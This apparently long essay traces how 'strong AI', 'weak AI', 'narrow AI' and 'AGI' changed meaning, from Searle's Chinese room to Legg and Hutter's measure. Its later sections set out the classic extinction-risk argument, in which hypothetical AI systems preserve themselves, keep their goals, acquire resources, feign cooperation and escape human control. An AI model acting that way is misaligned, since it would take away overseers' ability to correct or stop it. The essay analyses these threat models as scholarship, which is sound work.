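Searle had presented the example to researchers at several universities and published answers to their replies. The reply from Berkeley was that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room, who is only one part of it, doesn't. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2003) compare asking whether the man understands Chinese to asking whether a computer's processor can take cube roots. The computer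 as a whole can take them, although the processor can't do it alone.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in the system would either. He added that supporters of the reply had no reason to credit the system with understanding except that it gave the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

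Many critics think the memorising answer fails because the man might not understand something that goes on inside his own head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Ned Block and David Cole argued that memorising the program would produce something like two people in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese. Cole supported this by imagining that someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's. A suitable program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with a different set of memories in each language. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball although the person can't solve them. Russell and Norvig call the memorising a "red herring", since paper and human memory are two ways of running the same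 program.

The critics are right that Searle's own failure to understand doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands, but this gap in his argument isn't evidence that something does. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who sides with Searle, found it implausible that the procedure could produce a separate understanding without affecting the consciousness of the person carrying it out. The room's answers would be the same whichever side is right.

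### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested giving the computer a body. A robot with a camera, arms and legs could see hamburgers and pick them up, which would connect its symbol for "hamburger" to real hamburgers. On this view, such connections would give the symbols meaning, and the robot would understand them.

Searle made two objections. The first was that people who give this reply concede that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, because they add a relation to the outside world. For the second, he put the room inside the robot. Some of the incoming Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones move the arms and legs, but the man in the room doesn't know this and treats them like any other symbols.

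The philosopher Jerry Fodor disputed the second objection in a 1980 response that the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. He argued that a man sitting in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that one bad link doesn't show that every link would fail. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant.

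Searle's first objection is harder to answer. Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to have beliefs, and Crane agreed that thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols. Both argued that a suitably connected robot might understand, which is a weaker claim than strong AI as Searle defined it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a case in which the giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, following the rules and unaware of what is happening. The entry argues that Searle is not the one committing these acts, so any mind the robot has must be someone else's. The damage to Tokyo is the same whether or not the robot has a mind, so the case also separates the question of harm from the question of minds.

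Searle later restated the argument with three premises, which Russell and Norvig set out: programs are formal, meaning they work on the shapes of symbols; minds have contents, meaning thoughts are about things; and working on the shapes of symbols isn't enough to produce contents. If all three are true, running a program isn't enough to produce a mind. Russell and Norvig think the argument depends on the third premise, and that the Chinese room makes that premise seem obvious only to people already inclined to believe it.

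The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who also distrusted that intuition, compared the man shuffling paper to a person waving a magnet in a dark room. The person sees no light because the hand moves far too slowly to produce visible light, so it would be wrong to conclude that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The man may likewise be a poor guide to what a vastly faster and more complex system can do. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, though it leaves open whether such a system would understand anything.

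### Powerful machines without minds, and limited ones with them

Suppose a machine outperforms people at everything, including science, persuasion and war, by running a program. If Searle is right, its abilities are no evidence for strong AI. Someone with only Searle's two labels would have to call it "weak AI", but that stretches the term, because weak AI is a view about using computers to study the mind, and the machine might be useless for that.

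Suppose that Schank's program really did understand its stories about restaurants, simply because of how his team had programmed it. The first claim of strong AI would then be true, although the program could do almost nothing else. The second claim would be true only if the program also explained how people understand stories. "Strong" would still not refer to how powerful the program was.

People can also misread Searle's best-known comparison. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition is addition and a simulated chess game is a chess game, so the answer depends on whether mental processes are more like rainstorms or more like addition and chess. Neither side is discussing whether a program's output has real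 effects. A computer without any understanding can still transfer real money or steer a real car. So when Searle argued against fears about AI risk in 2014, he needed more than the conclusion of the Chinese room.

In the 1980 paper, Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted human beings as machines. He allowed that an artificial device could think too if it had the same power to cause thought as a brain has. Such a device wouldn't prove strong AI right, because its mind wouldn't come from its program alone. Some researchers replied that AI might one day include devices of this sort. Searle objected that this trivialized strong AI by redefining it as "whatever artificially produces and explains cognition".

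### The textbook version

Textbooks changed both of Searle's definitions. Russell and Norvig define the "weak AI hypothesis" as the assertion that machines could act intelligently, or at least as if they were intelligent. Their "strong AI hypothesis" is that machines that do so are actually thinking, not just simulating thought. They attribute both definitions to philosophers.

Weak AI in this sense is a claim about what machines can do, so evidence about their performance can support or undermine it. Russell and Norvig mention the psychologist Paul Meehl's review of 20 studies that compared trained experts with simple statistical methods at making predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The statistical methods predicted better in 19 of them. Russell and Norvig also describe a program for grading exam essays that agreed with human graders 97% of the time, about as often as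 two human graders agreed with each other. They point out that neither result requires the computer to have any insight.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Russell and Norvig discuss in their textbook, argued that formal rules could never capture human skill. If he was right, programs built from such rules will never act as intelligently as people, which counts against weak AI in the textbook's sense. Psychologists could still use those programs to test theories of memory, so weak AI in Searle's sense would still hold.

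Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of strong AI also differs from Searle's. It drops the claim that programs explain human thinking and no longer requires that a machine's mind come from its program. An electronic brain that thought because of its physical construction would count as strong AI under their definition but not under Searle's. Later in the same chapter, however, they describe the target of the Chinese room as the claim that running the right sort of program necessarily produces a mind, which is much closer to Searle's definition.

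The new definitions also made it easier to imagine "weak" and "strong" AI as lower and higher stages of development. In Searle's paper, they are rival views whose supporters can disagree about the same limited program. The textbook turned them into successive steps, since the question of whether a machine really thinks arises only once it acts intelligently.

Russell and Norvig had practical reasons for dividing the subject this way. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this difference in wording doesn't matter to the engineers who design them. They write that most AI researchers take weak AI for granted and don't care about strong AI as long as their programs work. But they add that all AI researchers should be concerned with the ethics of their work, and their list of possible dangers includes the end of the human race. They didn't treat weak AI as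 necessarily harmless or narrow. A machine that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation would meet their definition of it.

Versions of the textbook definition now also appear in philosophy reference works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says Searle defined weak AI as the view that "computers just simulate thought", although it adds that simulation is useful for studying the mind. The same encyclopedia's *Artificial Intelligence* describes weak AI as the view that there are, or could be, machines that act intelligently. *Philosophy and Ethics*, a set of university lecture slides (Kauchak, 2025), gives the textbook definition and adds that AI can develop "useful, powerful applications". Someone who learns the term from these slides would have little reason to connect it with psychology.

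Other teaching materials go further and leave the mind out of their definitions. The course slides *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety* note that "strong AI" later came to mean human-level AI, a usage the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to spread. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do something at least as well as a human. Under these definitions, a machine that outperforms people at everything is strong AI even if it has no mind, and a program that can only understand a few stories about restaurants is at most weak AI, even if it truly understands them.

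## 1997 to 2010: the terms narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

By the 1990s most AI researchers were building specialised programs, and people who wanted to discuss machines with general abilities had no settled name for them. Over the next decade they tried "strong AI", "real AI", "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", whose earliest known use is in a paper about war. These terms referred to a machine's abilities, whereas Searle had used "strong AI" for a claim about programs and minds.

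### Gubrud on automated war

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a nanotechnology conference. He argued that rival states with assemblers would be drawn into an extremely fast arms race. He thought that "advanced artificial general intelligence" could lead to much the same danger even if nobody ever built an assembler.

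Gubrud's definition covers both breadth and level of ability. It requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. People must also be able to use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud added that the systems need not be modelled on the brain or be "conscious", so one can apply the definition without settling the dispute over Searle's Chinese room.

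Gubrud's argument about danger starts from the claim that people limited weapons production during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers that could replace people in every role would remove this limit and produce a war machine that "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". Two evenly matched states with such machines would each fear falling behind, so each would have a reason to start arming first. Matching human intelligence would probably be enough to surpass it in practice, because a state could copy a trained program as often as its hardware allowed and would not need to spend 20 years educating each copy.

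This argument doesn't depend on misalignment, because the machines in it always follow orders. Gubrud also mentioned the worry that machines might escape human control, but he found a powerful technology "divided against itself" in war even more frightening.

The argument requires breadth only because people keep some power to delay as long as any stage of production or fighting still depends on them. Gubrud noted that computers were already replacing people in many lines of work, but thought the missing ingredient was "a general replacement for the human brain". A single general machine would be enough to remove people's power to delay, but a large set of specialised programs could also remove it if together they covered every stage.

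### Kurzweil's strong and narrow AI

In a 2002 article, Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same goal, machine intelligence at the human level, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an online timeline, quotes definitions he gave in 2005, the year he published *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" and strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence".

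Both definitions require at least human ability, so they differ only in breadth. A chess program that loses to most club players isn't narrow AI under Kurzweil's definition, because it doesn't match people at its one task. A program that did everything badly wouldn't count as strong AI either. People now commonly use "narrow" for any specialised program, good or bad, so the word no longer implies human-level ability.

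In the 2002 article, Kurzweil described narrow systems as gradually becoming less narrow, with no sharp break. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, also treated generality as a continuum, from responses fixed by an animal's genes, through the considerable learning ability of a dog, to human learning. If generality does increase by degrees, nobody can say exactly when a system stops being narrow, and an argument that a system is safe because it is narrow needs rechecking as the system improves.

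### The choice of "artificial general intelligence"

Some researchers felt their field had given up its original aim. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described a shift away from programs with people's general problem-solving abilities and towards "performance programs", which were competent only in particular areas of expertise. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, expected researchers to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

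A decade later, Pei Wang was still objecting that mainstream researchers worked on domain-specific problems and found domain-specific solutions (*Artificial Intelligence: What it is, and what it should be*, 2006). Wang wanted them to build general-purpose systems that could adapt to their environment and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. McCarthy had criticised MYCIN on similar grounds.

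Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the phrase but liked it better than the alternatives. He dates the book to 2005, though others give 2006 or 2007. He learned that Gubrud had already used the term only a few years after choosing the title.

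Goertzel and Pennachin had considered Kurzweil's term "strong AI" but saw two problems with it. First, its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was "a rather strong chess player". Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis Searle had attacked under that name. Although he was trying to avoid confusion, Goertzel changed this thesis when he summarised it. He describes it as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one, whereas Searle was attacking the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind.

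"AGI" also had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that "general" was problematic because no real system can be totally general, and each will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

The book's definition, which *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes, differs from Gubrud's. It requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied and complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. It doesn't mention human-level ability. A system that planned battles and ran factories better than any person but only carried out orders could be AGI under Gubrud's definition. It might not be under Goertzel and Pennachin's, because it might lack autonomy.

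Voss gave another definition, which Legg and Marcus Hutter included in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Voss's AGI acquires an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills by itself and can "improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". All these definitions require breadth, but they differ on level of ability, autonomy and self-improvement, which are among the properties that arguments about AI risk depend on most.

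In their book, Goertzel and Pennachin used "narrow AI" for research aimed at programs for specific tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. In this sense, "narrow" describes the purpose of the research, so narrow research could still produce a broad system.

### How "strong" changed its meaning

Kurzweil's writings show that by 2002 "strong" could refer to a machine's abilities, but not how it acquired that sense, so any explanation is an interpretation. Tyler suggests in *Against Strong AI* that people outside the expert debate noticed supporters of machine intelligence talking about "strong" AI and sceptics about "weak" AI, and naturally assumed that the words described how capable the machines were. Searle had meant the strength of a hypothesis. A strong hypothesis claims more than a weak one, so it is easier to refute.

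Tyler gives no examples of anyone making this mistake, but the grammar makes it plausible. In "the strong AI hypothesis", "strong" can describe the hypothesis. Shortened to "strong AI", the phrase seems to name a kind of AI. Searle had already used the short form in 1980.

Misunderstanding by outsiders can't be the whole explanation, because Nilsson, an insider, also used the terms for kinds of AI. He described weak AI as the kind that provides aids to human thought, and strong AI as the kind that tries to mechanise human-level intelligence. His description of weak AI is still fairly close to Searle's idea of the computer as a tool, but his description of strong AI is about ability and leaves out whether the machine would have a mind.

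Kurzweil probably helped to merge the pairs "strong/weak" and "general/narrow". According to Goertzel, he contrasted "strong" with "narrow" to avoid the insult in "weak". Readers who saw "strong" contrasted with both "weak" and "narrow" could easily conclude that those two words were synonyms. Once "AGI" had also become a name for what Kurzweil called strong AI, "strong" and "general" looked like synonyms too.

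A reader who knows only the new meaning can easily mistake the Chinese room for an argument against human-level machines.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

People who wanted to build AGI also had to explain how they would recognise it. Rohrer reported in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that when people asked AGI researchers how they would know they had succeeded, they collectively had to answer that they didn't yet know. Legg and Hutter had proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal statement, condensed from psychologists' definitions, that an agent's intelligence is how well it can reach its goals in "a wide range of environments".

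In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter thought that nearly any game, problem or test could be expressed this way.

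They then combined an agent's results in every such environment into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history.
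- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
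- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in a set called E, which contains all the environments that satisfy the limit on reward and that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because there are infinitely many of them, so an agent's score can't be a plain average. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone would continue with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. An intelligent agent should make the simpler guess, so their measure rewards agents for doing so on average.

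An invented example with two environments shows how the formula works. The simple environment has a complexity of 3 bits, so its weight is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The complex one has 10 bits, so its weight is 2^(−10), or about 0.001. The second and third columns of the table give each agent's expected reward.

| Agent | Simple environment | Complex environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
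| Specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Mediocre generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.063 |
| Specialist in the simple environment | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mediocre specialist in the simple environment | 0.504 | 0 | about 0.063 |

The generalist scores 0.5 × 0.125 plus 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.063. That is more than 60 times the first specialist's score, even though that specialist is perfect at the harder-to-describe task and the generalist isn't particularly good at anything.

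Legg and Hutter similarly argue that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The learner picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit at least some pattern in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

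However, the last two rows of the table show that the number merges breadth and level. A specialist in the simple environment gets twice the generalist's score. The mediocre specialist and the generalist both score 0.063, to three decimal places, although the generalist can do two things and the specialist only one.

Using only two environments exaggerates the problem. The full formula covers infinitely many, and Legg and Hutter note that a very high score would require an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. An agent that was good at only one thing could not get such a score. At lower scores, two agents can still get the same total even if one does fairly well in many environments and the other does very well in a few.

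The ranking also depends on the weights. If the two environments in the table counted equally, the first specialist and the generalist would tie with an average of one half each. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's effort to connect intelligence with good decisions across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to motivate the formula. Without that principle, the case for scoring the generalist 60 times higher is much weaker.

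The weighting can be misleading about risk. If the complex environment in the table were the design of a dangerous virus, the agent with the lowest score would be the most dangerous of the four. Legg and Hutter weren't trying to measure danger, but people who treat intelligence and danger as roughly the same would underestimate how dangerous this agent is.

No one can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and distinguished their definition from a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to build such a test, calls the original measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, but no computer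 could run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, and suggested that some learning algorithms might do at least as well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The measure therefore doesn't specify a score for "human level", the standard that Gubrud and Kurzweil had used.

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines a separate "degree of generality" to avoid merging how intelligent a system is with how widely its intelligence is spread. Each gets its own number, and the two together distinguish a brilliant specialist from a mediocre generalist.

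### Nilsson's employment test

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes Nilsson's 2005 proposal to replace the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides from 2008 give a sample of these jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

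The employment test measures breadth separately from level by fixing the level at "acceptable" and counting the jobs machines can do. If machines could do 30 out of 100 sampled jobs acceptably, the result would be 30%, and it would stay at 30% if they became the best in the world at those 30. Deep Blue would add almost nothing, since hardly anyone plays chess for a living. The test also uses people as the standard and includes physical work, which a program without a robot body can't do.

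Nilsson's test scores machines as a group, so a thousand specialised programs, each doing one job, could pass it without any of them being general. Nilsson argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The difference hardly matters for Gubrud's argument, because specialised programs could also remove people from the production of weapons. It matters more for arguments about a single system that can apply its abilities to any goal it chooses, since passing the test wouldn't prove that such a system existed.

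*What is AGI?* (2013), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the employment test more demanding than a "robot college student" test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as people do. It also reports that Nilsson later changed the test to measure the potential to automate jobs. Under this version, machines could pass even if laws or customers' preferences kept people in jobs the machines could do. Researchers who drew up a roadmap for AGI adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure in detail. OpenAI later defined AGI on a similar basis, referring to "economically valuable work".

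### The merged terms in recent papers

Three recent papers show that the terms still have no common meaning. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) is about existential risk, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) is a work of philosophy, and Rehak's paper is a critique of popular beliefs about AI.

| Paper | Weak AI | Strong AI | AGI | Chatbots |
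|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehak | Another name for narrow AI, which is useful only for its own task area | Another name for AGI | Learns by itself and thinks abstractly; has creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions | Weak |
| El Louadi and Ben Romdhane | Another name for narrow AI, which does precise tasks, often better than people | No definition | Can do any cognitive task that a person can | Weak |
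| List | Narrower than human intelligence | Closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality | Equals or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks | Strong |

None of the three uses "weak AI" in Searle's sense. Rehak and List both treat a chess program as weak, but they disagree about chatbots because Rehak judges them by purpose and List judges them by breadth. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane include "text processing" among the precise tasks of narrow AI, so they count everything that people do with text as one task.

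Rehak complains that people often use the terms for the two types of AI inaccurately and mix them up. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object to writers who use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, yet they treat "narrow" and "weak" as synonyms in the definitions that follow.

List's argument depends little on the labels "strong" and "weak", because its three conditions for free will can be applied without them. List asks whether an AI system acts on goals, whether it could have acted otherwise, and whether its own beliefs and desires control what it does.

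El Louadi and Ben Romdhane rely more on the distinction, classifying generative AI as narrow and calling AGI the "next milestone". They treat AGI as a boundary that no chatbot has crossed, whereas Kurzweil in 2002 had expected systems to become less narrow gradually. Their definition of AGI does at least concern only what a machine can do. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but felt nothing would count as AGI for them and for List, but not for Rehak. Such a machine could still run the automated factories and armies that worried Gubrud.

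## 2000 to 2014: risk arguments built on general intelligence

In Gubrud's argument about automated war, the machines were dangerous because they always followed orders. In the 2000s, other writers developed an argument about machines that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. If such a machine were far better than people at achieving goals, it might do enormous harm, and people might be unable to stop it. This became the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, and nearly every step refers to intelligence.

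In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) finds the whole argument in a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless carefully designed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two of the premises their usual names in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) and expanded the argument in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

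Müller and Cannon (2021) condense the argument into two premises in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The assumptions behind each step are easier to see in a longer version.

1. People could build a machine that surpasses them at achieving goals in nearly every field.
2. Such a machine could improve itself or design better machines, until the result was far more capable than any person.
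3. A machine at any level of ability could have almost any final goal, including one that is worthless or harmful to people.
4. Almost any final goal would give the machine reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal and acquire resources, so it would tend to do these things.
5. People could not reliably stop or correct a machine so much more capable than themselves.

The conclusion is that building such a machine would put humanity's survival at risk. This requires some reason to expect a harmful goal, but the third premise is only that one is possible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) restates the argument and includes such a reason, which is that it is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat.

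### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

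The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step assumes that no "defeater" prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

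The last step contains Good's reasoning. Chalmers numbered the machines, starting with the first AI+ as AI₁. Each AIₙ builds an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount. The chain continues only if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption.

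How far intelligence grows depends on whether the gains shrink with each generation. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%. Chalmers acknowledged that returns might diminish in this way, that intelligence might have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He still found the thesis plausible, partly because fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they invent. That evidence is suggestive, but it relies on an analogy between people and machines.

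### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom called the third premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible machine. A brilliant machine could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

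The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom used the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which includes the sort of reasoning GPS had tried to automate but leaves out wisdom and good values. To illustrate this, he borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his life around it.

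A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and want to do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, so a machine could know what is right and still not want to do it. Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override the moral belief, or it might be extremely good at planning without ever forming that belief.

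People may also find the thesis hard to accept because they project human motives onto other things. Bostrom quoted an example from a chapter by Yudkowsky, in which the covers of old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently took for granted that a giant insect would find a human attractive. An AI system could differ from us even more than an alien would, because an alien would have evolved, as we did.

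The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the evidence allows. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses orthogonality alone to argue that disaster is likely. Such an argument also needs evidence about how developers build systems and how reliably they can give them the goals they intend.

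### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such goals.

- Self-preservation: a system that no longer exists usually can't do anything more for its goal.
- Keeping its final goal: a system that wants paperclips will probably produce fewer of them if someone makes it want something else.
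- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology: it achieves more with the same materials and energy.
- Resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a talk on the paper at a workshop after the 2008 AGI conference. In the transcript, also titled *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that almost all sufficiently powerful AI systems, including all those discussed at the conference, would converge on the same architecture.

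Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise acquire resources just because it calculates that the best plans include doing so.

Even a modest goal might not prevent this. A machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue if checking had no downside and it had no better use for its resources.

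Bostrom's thesis has exceptions. A machine might change its final goal to make its promises credible to others, or because storing a complicated goal takes too many resources. A system without efficient ways to gather and use more resources may do better to use what it already has, and powerful rivals may have taken everything worth acquiring. The thesis therefore describes what many systems would do in many situations, and it is most worrying for a system with no serious rivals.

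The thesis also gives a reason to distrust good behaviour. A machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits. If its circumstances changed so that destroying humanity would produce more, its behaviour would change even though its goal stayed the same.

### Mind, breadth and level in each premise

"General intelligence" can suggest that a machine has a mind, that its abilities are broad, or that it performs at a high level. The table shows which of these each premise requires.

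| Premise | Mind | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surpassing people | Not required | Nearly every field | Above human |
| 2. Self-improvement | Not required | Only the skills used to design AI | Good enough to improve on its own design |
| 3. Almost any goal | Not required, if a "goal" is whatever outcome the system's actions promote | None in particular | Every level, including the highest |
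| 4. Self-preservation and resources | Not required, on the same understanding of "goal" | Enough to take account of the world outside its task | Good enough to find useful steps and carry them out |
| 5. Escaping control | Not required | Enough to deal with every way people might stop it | Above human in those fields |

Chalmers disagreed with Searle about machine minds, but his argument did not depend on settling that dispute. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. If machines produced apparently superintelligent outputs, he argued, they would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

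*Superintelligence* takes the same approach. In a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and calls the definition "noncommittal" about conscious experience. He adds in an endnote that a superintelligent machine could have real intentionality, contrary to Searle's view, but that this seems irrelevant to the book.

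Breadth matters most for the fourth premise. More computing power might well help a chess program win, but an ordinary chess program can't act on this because it represents only the board. It can't plan to buy a faster computer or notice that someone is about to switch it off. To do either, a system needs some knowledge of computers, money and people.

The classic argument depends on a system's level of ability as well as its generality. A general but mediocre system might have all that knowledge and still fail to make any money or to stop people from unplugging it. It could count as AGI under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which doesn't mention human-level ability, without satisfying the first and fifth premises. So "AGI is dangerous" follows from the argument only if the definition of AGI requires a high enough level of ability.

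The last two premises also require some autonomy, since a system that only answers questions doesn't carry out plans of its own. And the abilities have to work together toward one goal, in a single agent or a group that acts like one.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

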